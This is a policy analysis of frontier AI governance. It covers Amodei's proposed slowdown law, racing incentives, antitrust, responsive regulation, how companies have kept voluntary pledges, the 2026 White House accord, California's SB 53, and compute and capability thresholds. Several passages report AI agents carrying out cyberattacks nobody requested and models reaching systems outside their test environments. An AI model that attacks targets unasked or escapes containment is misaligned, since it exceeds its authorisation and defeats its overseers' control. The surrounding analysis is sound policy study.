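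Two developments had changed his mind. AI was increasingly speeding up the development of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He argued that an extra year or two to study current models could greatly reduce the risk.

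Amodei proposed slowing development without halting it. Anthropic immediately committed to one part of the plan, giving outside evaluators such as the nonprofit METR the same kind of access as employees. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones. The evaluators matter to the other parts because a company is unlikely to honour an agreement if it can't tell whether its rivals are honouring it.

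On 30 November, Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlined a federal law with five elements. The commentator Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarises them. For companies at or near the frontier, the law would require:

- a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents;
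- tests by the government or licensed third parties, with the power to block internal training as well as release;
- embedded evaluators, modelled on the supervisors who work inside banks;
- a waiting period before a significantly more capable model could help to improve the next one;
- capability thresholds beyond which a company could not train or deploy a model unless its safety and security had improved to match.

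Amodei wants states to remain free to go further in most areas. He also wants to keep existing tort liability but says it is not enough by itself, in a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

The competition principle supports some of these elements better than others. A company can write a risk assessment without losing much ground in the race, and Anthropic already publishes them. A long waiting period, however, slows the company down. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted one of only 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The game would lead one to expect this gap from a company that wants to be careful but has rivals that may not. Constantin notes that the day before the announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for the leap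 in its Gemini model.

However, Anthropic has made some sacrifices for safety on its own. It delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, in addition to the dozens it moved earlier. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

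In the two-company game, each company is either cautious or not, but a real company can choose how cautious to be. Anthropic evidently doesn't need a law to make it wait 14 days. The principle applies to waiting beyond that, and even there the evidence is incomplete, because Amodei describes the wait as an experiment that may grow longer.

The companies' support for a slowdown also needs careful reading, because a rule that slows everyone equally keeps the leader in front. The media scholar Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous but points out that Anthropic is currently winning it, and he disputes that its chief executive should decide the pace. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to the September essay. Their support is more persuasive than Amodei's, since a slowdown would make it harder for them to catch up,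 but neither had to give anything up to offer it.

### Safety as a selling point

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects a coordinated slowdown, arguing that the market and the law already give developers strong reasons to build safe systems that do what users want (Business Times, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months*, 2026). As the headline indicates, Meta had held back its own agent, Muse, without an industry-wide agreement.

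He objects to the numbers in the game. Suppose a careful company earns a bonus because customers trust it, recruits admire it or it avoids lawsuits. If the bonus is worth more than 1, the company does better by taking care whatever its rival does, just as it would under a penalty of more than 1, so no law is needed.

Amodei supplies some of the best evidence for such a bonus. He asks job candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to explain this to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one. Anthropic's shares also rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day it announced the delay, although one morning's share price is weak evidence of what investors think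 about safety.

But a company earns this bonus only for safeguards that outsiders can see and value. A customer will pay for an agent that does not delete files, but has little reason to pay for a 90-day wait before the developer uses a model in its own research. Rivals can also copy the visible part of a practice, such as publishing a framework, without adopting the expensive part.

Amodei acknowledges that the race-to-the-top strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to compete on capability as well as safety, and that the safety standard it sets is still far too low. Amodei believes that safety has commercial value, but he still wants a law.

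### Antitrust law as the obstacle

American antitrust law discourages AI companies from agreeing to slow down, even if they would all prefer to. It forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact to hold back better models would resemble a pact to restrict output. Good intentions may not excuse such a pact. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and rejected the society's argument that price competition would endanger the public. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

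Perhaps, then, Congress should exempt safety agreements from antitrust law and let the companies choose the safeguards. The companies could even sign a contract requiring any of them that hurried to pay damages, which would have the same effect as the penalty in the game.

But a contract binds only the companies that sign it. Zuckerberg has rejected a coordinated slowdown, and a single capable company outside the agreement could take the payoff of 4 while the signatories got 0. An exemption might also give companies cover to collude on prices. A statute that set the waiting period itself would avoid both problems, because it would bind every company in the country and require no agreement between competitors. The case for an exemption is therefore strongest when every serious competitor is willing to sign.

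### Rivals abroad

A national statute can't bind every competitor either. In a private call opposing a national AI regulator, Zuckerberg told President Trump that a delay of "even a month" could put the American lead over China at risk, according to Tech Times UK's *Zuckerberg Privately Warned Trump on AI Regulation* (2026). The warning seems inconsistent with Meta's decision to delay Muse for months. But a law would slow every American company, while Meta's delay slowed only Meta, so the two are compatible if other American companies stayed ahead of China in the meantime.

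Regulation could also drive users to foreign systems even if a country keeps its technical lead. In July, Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other companies warned that "premature restrictions" on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would drive more users to Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). A government can partly address this by applying its rules to foreign companies that sell in its market, as the EU does. It would still have little control over models that people download, and none over what a Chinese laboratory does internally.

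How much a delay matters depends on the size of the lead. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A one-month delay would use up between a twelfth and a sixth of that lead. Two 90-day delays would use up a six-month lead if all progress stopped during them, but progress would continue because companies could keep doing research with older models.

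Amodei takes the danger seriously, and opposes a complete pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But according to Mowshowitz's summary, he thinks the United States has other ways to hold China back and a big enough lead to take reasonable precautions. He wants tighter export controls and supports three bills to that end, including one on chip security. The export controls, if they work, would lengthen the lead, while the waiting periods would shorten it. A lead makes AI safer only if the leader is willing to give up some of it for safety, and people who value the lead for military or economic reasons may not accept that.

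The other reply is to bring the foreign rival into an agreement. Amodei welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but it would not limit what either country builds. A binding limit would be harder to achieve because no authority can fine both governments. They would need to keep the agreement out of self-interest.

That is possible if the game continues for many rounds. Suppose each side takes care until the other hurries, and then hurries in every later round. A side that hurries first gains 1 in that round but loses 2 in each later round, when it gets 1 instead of 3. Taking care is better if the chance of another round is always above one third. Each side must also be able to see what the other is doing, and Amodei concedes that verifying compliance would be difficult. Recursive self-improvement also threatens the agreement, because if one burst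 of progress could decide the race, there might be no later round in which to punish the side that hurried.

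## Whether companies keep their promises

A government can play the same kind of repeated game with its own companies, leaving a matter to them while their voluntary practice works and legislating when it fails. Under this principle, regulation depends on the companies' record, so the same safeguard could be voluntary in one decade and compulsory in the next.

### Responsive regulation

The best-known version of the principle comes from *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite. They wanted to know when a regulator should punish and when it should persuade. Firms hide information and look for loopholes if the regulator punishes every breach, but firms that never meant to comply will exploit a regulator that only persuades. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore recommend that the regulator start with persuasion, escalate when a firm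 does not comply, and return to persuasion once it does.

They drew the sanctions as a pyramid. Persuasion forms the wide base, with warning letters above it, then civil penalties, criminal penalties, the suspension of a licence and, at the tip, its permanent loss. The regulator can settle most cases near the base because firms know it can impose the sanctions higher up. A second pyramid applies to whole industries, which begin with self-regulation. If that fails, the state moves them to enforced self-regulation, and then to ordinary regulation with increasingly automatic punishment.

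A regulator whose only sanction is to close a firm can't credibly threaten to use it over a late report, so the moderate penalties in the middle of the pyramid are as necessary as the severe ones at the tip. American federal policy on frontier AI has a gap in the middle. The government can persuade developers or restrict a model with an export control order, but no federal statute sets a fine for a developer that breaks its own safety framework.

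Ayres and Braithwaite also feared that officials and firms who deal with each other for years would grow too close. They proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in the negotiations and the right to bring cases themselves.

### What it means for self-governance to work

Nobody can show that self-governance has failed unless a company has made a promise specific enough to break. xAI made one in August 2025, when its safety framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that had scored 71.9 per cent, according to Gallagher's article for the watchdog group the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Outsiders can judge that excuse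 because the promise contained a number, but they could not have done so if xAI had promised only to take honesty seriously.

Outsiders must also be able to observe what the company does, and the company must believe that a breach would bring legislation closer. Suppose that breaking a promise saves a company *s*, and that outsiders discover the breach with probability *d*. If they do, the company loses *r* in reputation, and the chance of a law that would cost it *c* rises by *t*. A company that cares only about money keeps the promise if

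*d*(*r* + *tc*) > *s*.

Suppose that breaking a promise saves a company $100 million, that discovery would do $20 million of damage to its reputation, and that a resulting law would cost it $1 billion. If outsiders discover half of all breaches, the company keeps its promise only if discovery raises the chance of legislation by more than 18 percentage points. If they discover one breach in ten, the increase must exceed 98 points, and no legislature could make a threat that strong believable.

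The threat is weaker still when several companies have made the same promise. If rivals are already breaking theirs, one more breach hardly changes the chance of a law, so *t* is close to zero. A company that would welcome a law binding its competitors may even count *c* as a gain.

For most of the period since 2023, companies faced little threat of federal legislation. Those that made pledges at the White House that year agreed to honour them until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Tech Policy Press' *How tech companies can make recent AI commitments count* warned that such regulations might take a long time to arrive in the United States, and Congress has still not enacted any. The threat became more credible after the Democrats' victories in November 2026.

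### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

Seven companies made the first White House commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Skeet, *Collaborative AI Governance Arrives at the White House*). Nine more joined over the following year. The eight commitments covered subjects such as testing models before release, protecting their weights and helping people recognise AI-generated content.

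Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and looked for public evidence that each company had met each item. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. On the security of model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

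These scores measure disclosure more directly than conduct. A company that protects its weights well but says nothing about it gets zero, even though there are good reasons to keep security details from thieves. A company may also get credit for publishing a policy that its staff ignore. The low scores therefore don't prove that companies broke their promises, but they do show that the public could not tell whether companies had kept them. By the reasoning above, that makes breaking promises more attractive.

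Sixteen companies initially signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 (The Washington Times, 2024). They promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. The first promise had a date and was easy to check. xAI met the deadline only with a draft that was largely placeholders, and published a fuller version six months late. Gallagher cites the International AI Safety Report's count of 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025.

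In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray, Simeon Campos and Henry Papadatos scored 12 such frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The results ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 52 per cent. The scores measure the quality of the promises, so a company could score 8 per cent and still do everything it promised in its framework. The Seoul signatories had agreed to publish frameworks, and most of those that did published weak ones.

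### The AI Safety Index

The most recent broad assessment is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. In the category for strategies against existential risk, no company scored above a D+.

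The experts graded companies against their own idea of adequate safety, so a low grade doesn't necessarily mean the company broke a promise. On one indicator, companies get credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which measures agreement with a political position. Each expert also chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so nobody else can reproduce the result. Comparisons over time are more informative, because 35 of the indicators carried over from the previous edition. Between the two editions, Meta rose from a D, OpenAI slipped from a C+ and xAI dropped from a D.

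The most important finding on company promises comes from the Future of Life Institute, which reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped commitments to pause unilaterally if a model approaches a danger threshold. A compliance study would not show this, because it would count a company that rewrote its promise and then kept the new version as fully compliant.

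The experts stopped collecting evidence two months before the European Commission could enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, so Mistral's last place may not show that European law achieves little.

### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Frontier AI is only a few years old, but other dangerous industries have tried self-regulation for decades. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical manufacturers responded with Responsible Care, which their trade association launched in 1989 (Lenox 2004, *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*). Members had to adopt codes of practice on matters such as pollution and plant safety. Jennifer Nash found that such codes emerged in industries that the public and government considered unsafe or untrustworthy.

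King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. American factories must report their toxic emissions to the government, so they had data on members and non-members from before and after the launch. They weighted the emissions by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same industry. Members improved more slowly than non-members, and the companies that joined tended to be dirtier than their peers to begin with.

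The comparison can't establish what members would have emitted without the programme, and they may have differed from other companies in ways the data did not capture. But it counts heavily against the claim that membership was a sign of good behaviour. The industry was getting cleaner overall, and in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. An observer who looked only at total emissions would have credited Responsible Care with the improvement, even though companies outside the programme were improving faster.

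Lenox uses three terms from economics for how such schemes go wrong. Under adverse selection, the worst performers are the most eager to join because they most need the good reputation. Under moral hazard, a company makes less effort once it has joined because outsiders can't see how hard it is trying. Free riders leave the work to others but still benefit from the industry's improved reputation. *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham 1994), a report for an Australian research council, had already identified collective action problems in Responsible Care.

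The industry later replaced its codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme that outsiders verified. King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving Responsible Care. He thinks effective programmes need impartial checks and outside pressure, either from campaigning organisations or the threat of regulation.

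American nuclear operators did better. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The political scientist Joseph Rees described its methods in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Teams of INPO staff and engineers from other utilities spent about two weeks inspecting each plant and gave it a grade. INPO's president revealed the grades to the chief executives at a closed annual meeting, where a manager with a bad grade had to face the others. Grades also affected what a utility paid for insurance.

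INPO could be harsh. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO had been warning the plant's owner for years, and it then sent the owner's board a scathing letter about the management. The two top executives soon left. Across the industry, unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one per reactor a year by the end of the 1990s.

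INPO deserves only part of the credit. The Commission tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and utilities earned more from reactors that ran without interruption. Rees stressed that peer pressure worked partly because INPO could turn to a regulator that could close a plant.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Members of a trade association | Every operator of an American nuclear plant | Most leading developers, under differing pledges |
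| Who inspects | Mostly the companies themselves | INPO staff and engineers from other utilities | Company staff and evaluators whom the company admits |
| What a poor performer faces | No explicit sanction | Shame before its peers, dearer insurance, and a regulator that can close the plant | Bad publicity and modest fines under state law |
| Competition | Companies compete for customers | Mostly regional monopolies at first | A race between a few companies |
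| Measures of safety | Reported toxic emissions | Shutdowns, equipment failures, radiation doses | No agreed measure |

Like the nuclear industry, frontier AI has few companies, which makes it easier for each to watch the others. But nuclear utilities in separate regions lost nothing by sharing what they knew, while an AI developer that did so might give away an advantage. Nuclear operators also believed that one more accident anywhere could close all their plants. An AI company may instead expect to gain customers from a rival that has an accident.

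### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The company signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside a test environment.

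Companies that train and deploy frontier models agreed to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
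4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The first, second and fourth layers resemble how banks organise risk management, and the third goes beyond what SB 53 requires. But as Mascellino describes them, none of the four sends the auditor's findings to the public or to a regulator. The accord creates no legal duty or penalty. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

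The accord does mention that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the people involved read this differently. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Responsive regulation depends on companies taking a view close to Amodei's, because if they regard the accord as final, they have no further sanction to fear.

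The government has since put some pressure on the companies. In October its new AI task force told them to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. In December the companies agreed with the task force to have internal safety teams and outside evaluators in place by 31 December, and internal controls and independent review committees by 31 January 2027. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one.

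Two Washington think tanks disagreed about the Joint Commitment on Frontier AI. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed a path towards a standard for self-regulation and called it "in many ways a positive step", though he thought it left other questions about frontier AI unanswered. Wheeler (2026), writing for Brookings in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objected that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Brookings had made a similar argument in July about standards that AI executives offered to the G7 governments. *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting the offer only if governments and civil society helped to write the standards and could enforce them.

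The two think tanks agree on the facts, since a standard for self-regulation is one that companies define. The experience of the older industries gives more support to Wheeler's worry. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme also had codes, internal management systems and the backing of top executives, but its results were disappointing until outsiders began to check. The accord does include an outside check, which makes it stronger than Responsible Care was in the 1990s. How much stronger depends on what the auditors may examine and whether anyone outside the company learns what they find.

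The deadlines make some of the promises testable. By February 2027, anyone should be able to ask each signatory to name its auditor, but finding out whether the controls work will be much harder.

The Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December 2026, are harder to test. King Charles convened AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British conference organisation, then ran the confidential talks that produced the ten principles. They call for AI that serves people and the environment, prudence in frontier AI development, and human accountability. According to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), humans should also remain responsible for the most consequential decisions. The foundation says in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) that it did not aim to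 prescribe a regulatory system.

It isn't clear who promised what. LaCasse describes Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories, but the Ditchley Foundation refers only to participants from those companies. The principles may influence how executives think, though a future compliance study would have little to measure.

### The first year of California's law

SB 53 turned some of these voluntary promises into duties on 1 January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that regulating early might entrench rules that do not work, while waiting might leave the public exposed. The law therefore lets companies design their own safety practices but gives public bodies some means of checking them, and it is meant to produce evidence for later legislation. In Ayres and Braithwaite's terms, California has moved one level up the pyramid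 of strategies, to enforced self-regulation.

Critics soon accused two companies of breaking their frameworks. In February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, that rating should have triggered safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own. OpenAI admitted in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard, but called the wording ambiguous. It said the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that it had no robust way to test for that ability. Two outside commentators, Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous.

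The complaint against Google concerns Deep Think, a reasoning mode that Google updated the same month. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run new risk evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the evaluations of the older model still applied, and later that Google had carried out additional ones. The group suspects that the update ran on a new model, which Google announced a week later. This case is weaker than the one against OpenAI because the additional evaluations may have been adequate, although nobody outside the company could check them.

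Gallagher reports no penalty in either case, and complains that no independent body settles such disputes before a model is released. Under SB 53, the California attorney general can sue a developer only after the release, and the fine is tiny compared with a large developer's revenue.

Little else about the law's first year is public. The state's Office of Emergency Services need not produce its first anonymised summary of incident reports until 2027. Ziosi and colleagues list basic choices that California still faces, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks must be and how officials should sort incident reports. They also want the state to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The state has barely tried enforcement, so it is too early to say that enforced self-regulation has failed in California.

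Some of the legislators responsible for these laws already want more. In September, the lead sponsors of what they call the three strongest state laws called reports of AI agents hacking companies a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). Under the responsive principle, an incident is a reason to escalate if it shows that a voluntary practice has failed. An escape from a test environment is decent evidence of such a failure, although the companies can point out that they disclosed several of the incidents themselves.

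### What a good record can prove

Even an excellent record might be of little help to a legislature in predicting whether companies will keep their promises. The promises they have kept so far were mostly easy to keep, such as publishing a document or running a test. In the inequality above, the saving from a breach grows as models become more valuable, while the chance of discovery may stay the same. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard their scaling policies once these became inconvenient, and Gallagher regards Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026 as an example. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, wrote that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had given in to that pressure.

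Defenders of self-governance can answer that reputation also becomes more valuable as a company grows, and that Anthropic accepted a costly delay to its next model. The delay is better evidence that companies keep their promises than published frameworks are, but it comes from only one company, which chose how long the delay would last.

A record is even less informative about catastrophes, because they are rare. Suppose each of nine companies has an independent 5 per cent risk of causing one in any given year. The chance that all nine get through three years without a catastrophe is 0.95²⁷, or about 25 per cent. If the annual risk were 1 per cent, the chance would be about 76 per cent. Three years without a catastrophe are therefore only about three times as likely at the lower risk as at the higher one, so a legislature that began with serious doubts should keep most of them.

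Nuclear regulators had more evidence. A hundred reactors running for ten years provide a thousand reactor-years of experience, and INPO could also count small failures that might have led to large ones. Even so, in 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. INPO and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had both missed it. For AI, the responsive principle has to rely on small failures too, so incident reporting deserves more attention than the absence of disasters. If companies report only their least embarrassing incidents, the legislature may not learn that self-governance has failed until a catastrophe happens.

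Punishing broken promises also risks encouraging companies to make vague ones. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and, shortly before the law took effect, published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the company's voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. The detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, where California cannot enforce them. This need not be cynical, since any careful lawyer would advise against making an ambition legally enforceable. If Anthropic could not have kept those promises voluntary, it might have published less.

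The usual remedy is for someone other than the company to set a minimum standard. Gallagher accepts that policymakers should not write the technical rules, but points to American accounting, where an expert nonprofit board writes the standards under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. A similar board for AI could specify what a company's framework must contain. Companies could set themselves higher goals without being fined for missing them, and auditors would have a standard to check against. An auditor who tested Anthropic against its compliance framework today would probably conclude that it passed.

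## Capability thresholds

Under this principle, developers follow their own policies for models below a defined level of dangerous ability, but must meet a minimum standard set by someone else for models that reach it. These duties depend on what the model can do, so a company that had kept all its promises would face the same duties as one that had broken them all.

The argument for capability thresholds is that most AI models could not cause a catastrophe, whoever used them, so binding rules on those models would waste time and money. Dangerous abilities appear as models improve, but testers can detect them early enough for stricter duties to take effect. A law that covers only models with dangerous abilities would therefore protect the public while leaving most of the industry alone. The argument's weak point is that testers may notice a dangerous ability late or never, which would leave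 the model unregulated when regulation matters most.

When the US government responded to Anthropic's Mythos in 2026, it had no predefined capability threshold to go by. CSIS observes that the voluntary frameworks were not designed for abilities like Mythos's. Had a threshold been written in advance, Anthropic would have known what to expect.

### Five kinds of threshold

Laws and company policies use several kinds of threshold, often in the same document.

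| Threshold | What it measures | Example | When people can know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | What a system can do | It can guide an amateur through making a known pathogen | After testing, if the tests are good |
| Compute | The calculation used in training | More than 10²⁶ operations | Roughly, before training starts |
| Company size | Revenue or spending | Revenue above $500 million a year | When the company closes its accounts |
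| Risk | The chance and severity of harm, given the safeguards | A yearly chance above 1 in 10,000 of an attack that kills a thousand people | Only as an estimate |
| Harm | How bad an outcome must be for the law to count it | More than 50 deaths | After the event, or in a forecast |

A model can exceed a capability threshold while staying below a risk threshold. For example, a model that could help make a pathogen is highly capable, but the risk may be low if only ten vetted scientists can use it. Harm thresholds define which outcomes a law covers. According to CSIS, every current state bill counts a risk as catastrophic only above a threshold of between 50 and 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The EU also counts disrupted infrastructure, violated rights and environmental damage.

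### How a capability threshold works

Suppose a legislature wants stricter duties for any model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. With invented figures, it would need to go through six steps:

1. Experts write a threat model, which describes how the harm would come about. The amateur must choose a pathogen, obtain it, grow it and release it. The experts identify the stages at which amateurs now fail because they lack advice, since a model can't supply equipment.
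2. The legislature or an agency sets the level. If 5 per cent of amateurs can complete the hardest laboratory stage with textbooks and a search engine, it might decide that a model is too dangerous to leave to company policy once it raises that figure to 20 per cent.
3. Testers measure the model's ability. They can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use written questions, or a trial in which volunteers attempt a harmless procedure of similar difficulty and only half of them have the model's help.
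4. The agency adds a safety margin. If ability rises by 1 percentage point a month, tests take place every three months and testers may underestimate ability by 5 points, a model could be 8 points above its last result. The duties should then begin at 12 per cent.
5. The law attaches duties to the result. They might include protecting the model's weights from theft, filtering users' requests, notifying the government or delaying release.
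6. The agency revises the threshold. Better screening by companies that sell DNA would make the same ability less dangerous, while a new way of getting answers out of models would make old test results unreliable.

Testers can estimate how much a model helps amateurs, but how much help the law should allow is a political choice. California has left that choice to the companies, which set the thresholds in their own safety frameworks.

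### The numbers in current law

American state AI laws apply to companies based on their size and the total computation used in training. Computation is measured in FLOPs, which are single floating-point operations such as multiplications.

| Law | Training computation | Company size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk above 10²⁵ | No test | Duties apply since August 2025 |
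| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ | Most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Above 10²⁶ | The same | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Above 10²⁶ | The same | Enacted in 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | Above 10²⁶ | No test, but training had to cost over $100 million | Vetoed in 2024 |

New York aligned its definitions with California's when it amended its law, according to *The new frontier*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Illinois copied the same two figures, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In California, a company that meets only the computation threshold is a "frontier developer" with lighter duties (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026). The revenue threshold includes affiliates,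 so a large company can't avoid it by putting its models in a small subsidiary. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update these definitions.

The European figure works differently because the EU's legal threshold is based on capability. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that the AI Act's formal test is whether a model has "high impact capabilities", which evaluations or a European Commission decision can establish. Training above 10²⁵ FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has them, which the provider may try to rebut. The Commission can also designate a smaller model. CSIS's comparison, which runs to June 2026, still describes the European threshold as lower than the American ones. Caputo expects the computation figure to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because it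 gives officials a definite answer.

A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six times a model's parameter count times the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data. Caputo puts the training data of leading models in early 2025 at about 15 trillion tokens. For a model with a trillion parameters, that gives 6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is nine times the EU's threshold and just below California's.

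### Why laws count computation

Computation became the usual proxy for capability because of scaling laws. During pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Its errors fall predictably as developers add computation and data, and fewer errors have usually meant more ability. A regulator could therefore guess roughly how capable a model would be before anyone trained it, which no test of ability allows. Computation is also easier to monitor than ability. Large training runs need scarce chips and a great deal of electricity, so few companies can attempt them and governments can see who does.

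Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) that nobody has shown that models become dangerous at 10²⁶ FLOP. SB 1047's supporters chose that threshold to capture the generation of models after GPT-4. Soon after the bill's veto in September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason before answering. It did this through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Both o1 and a much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and o1-mini almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. These models also do better when they have more time to think, which uses computation after training.

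Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. Developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning at about the same time, though the timing doesn't prove that this caused the faster rise. Better software also lets developers reach a given level of capability with less computation each year.

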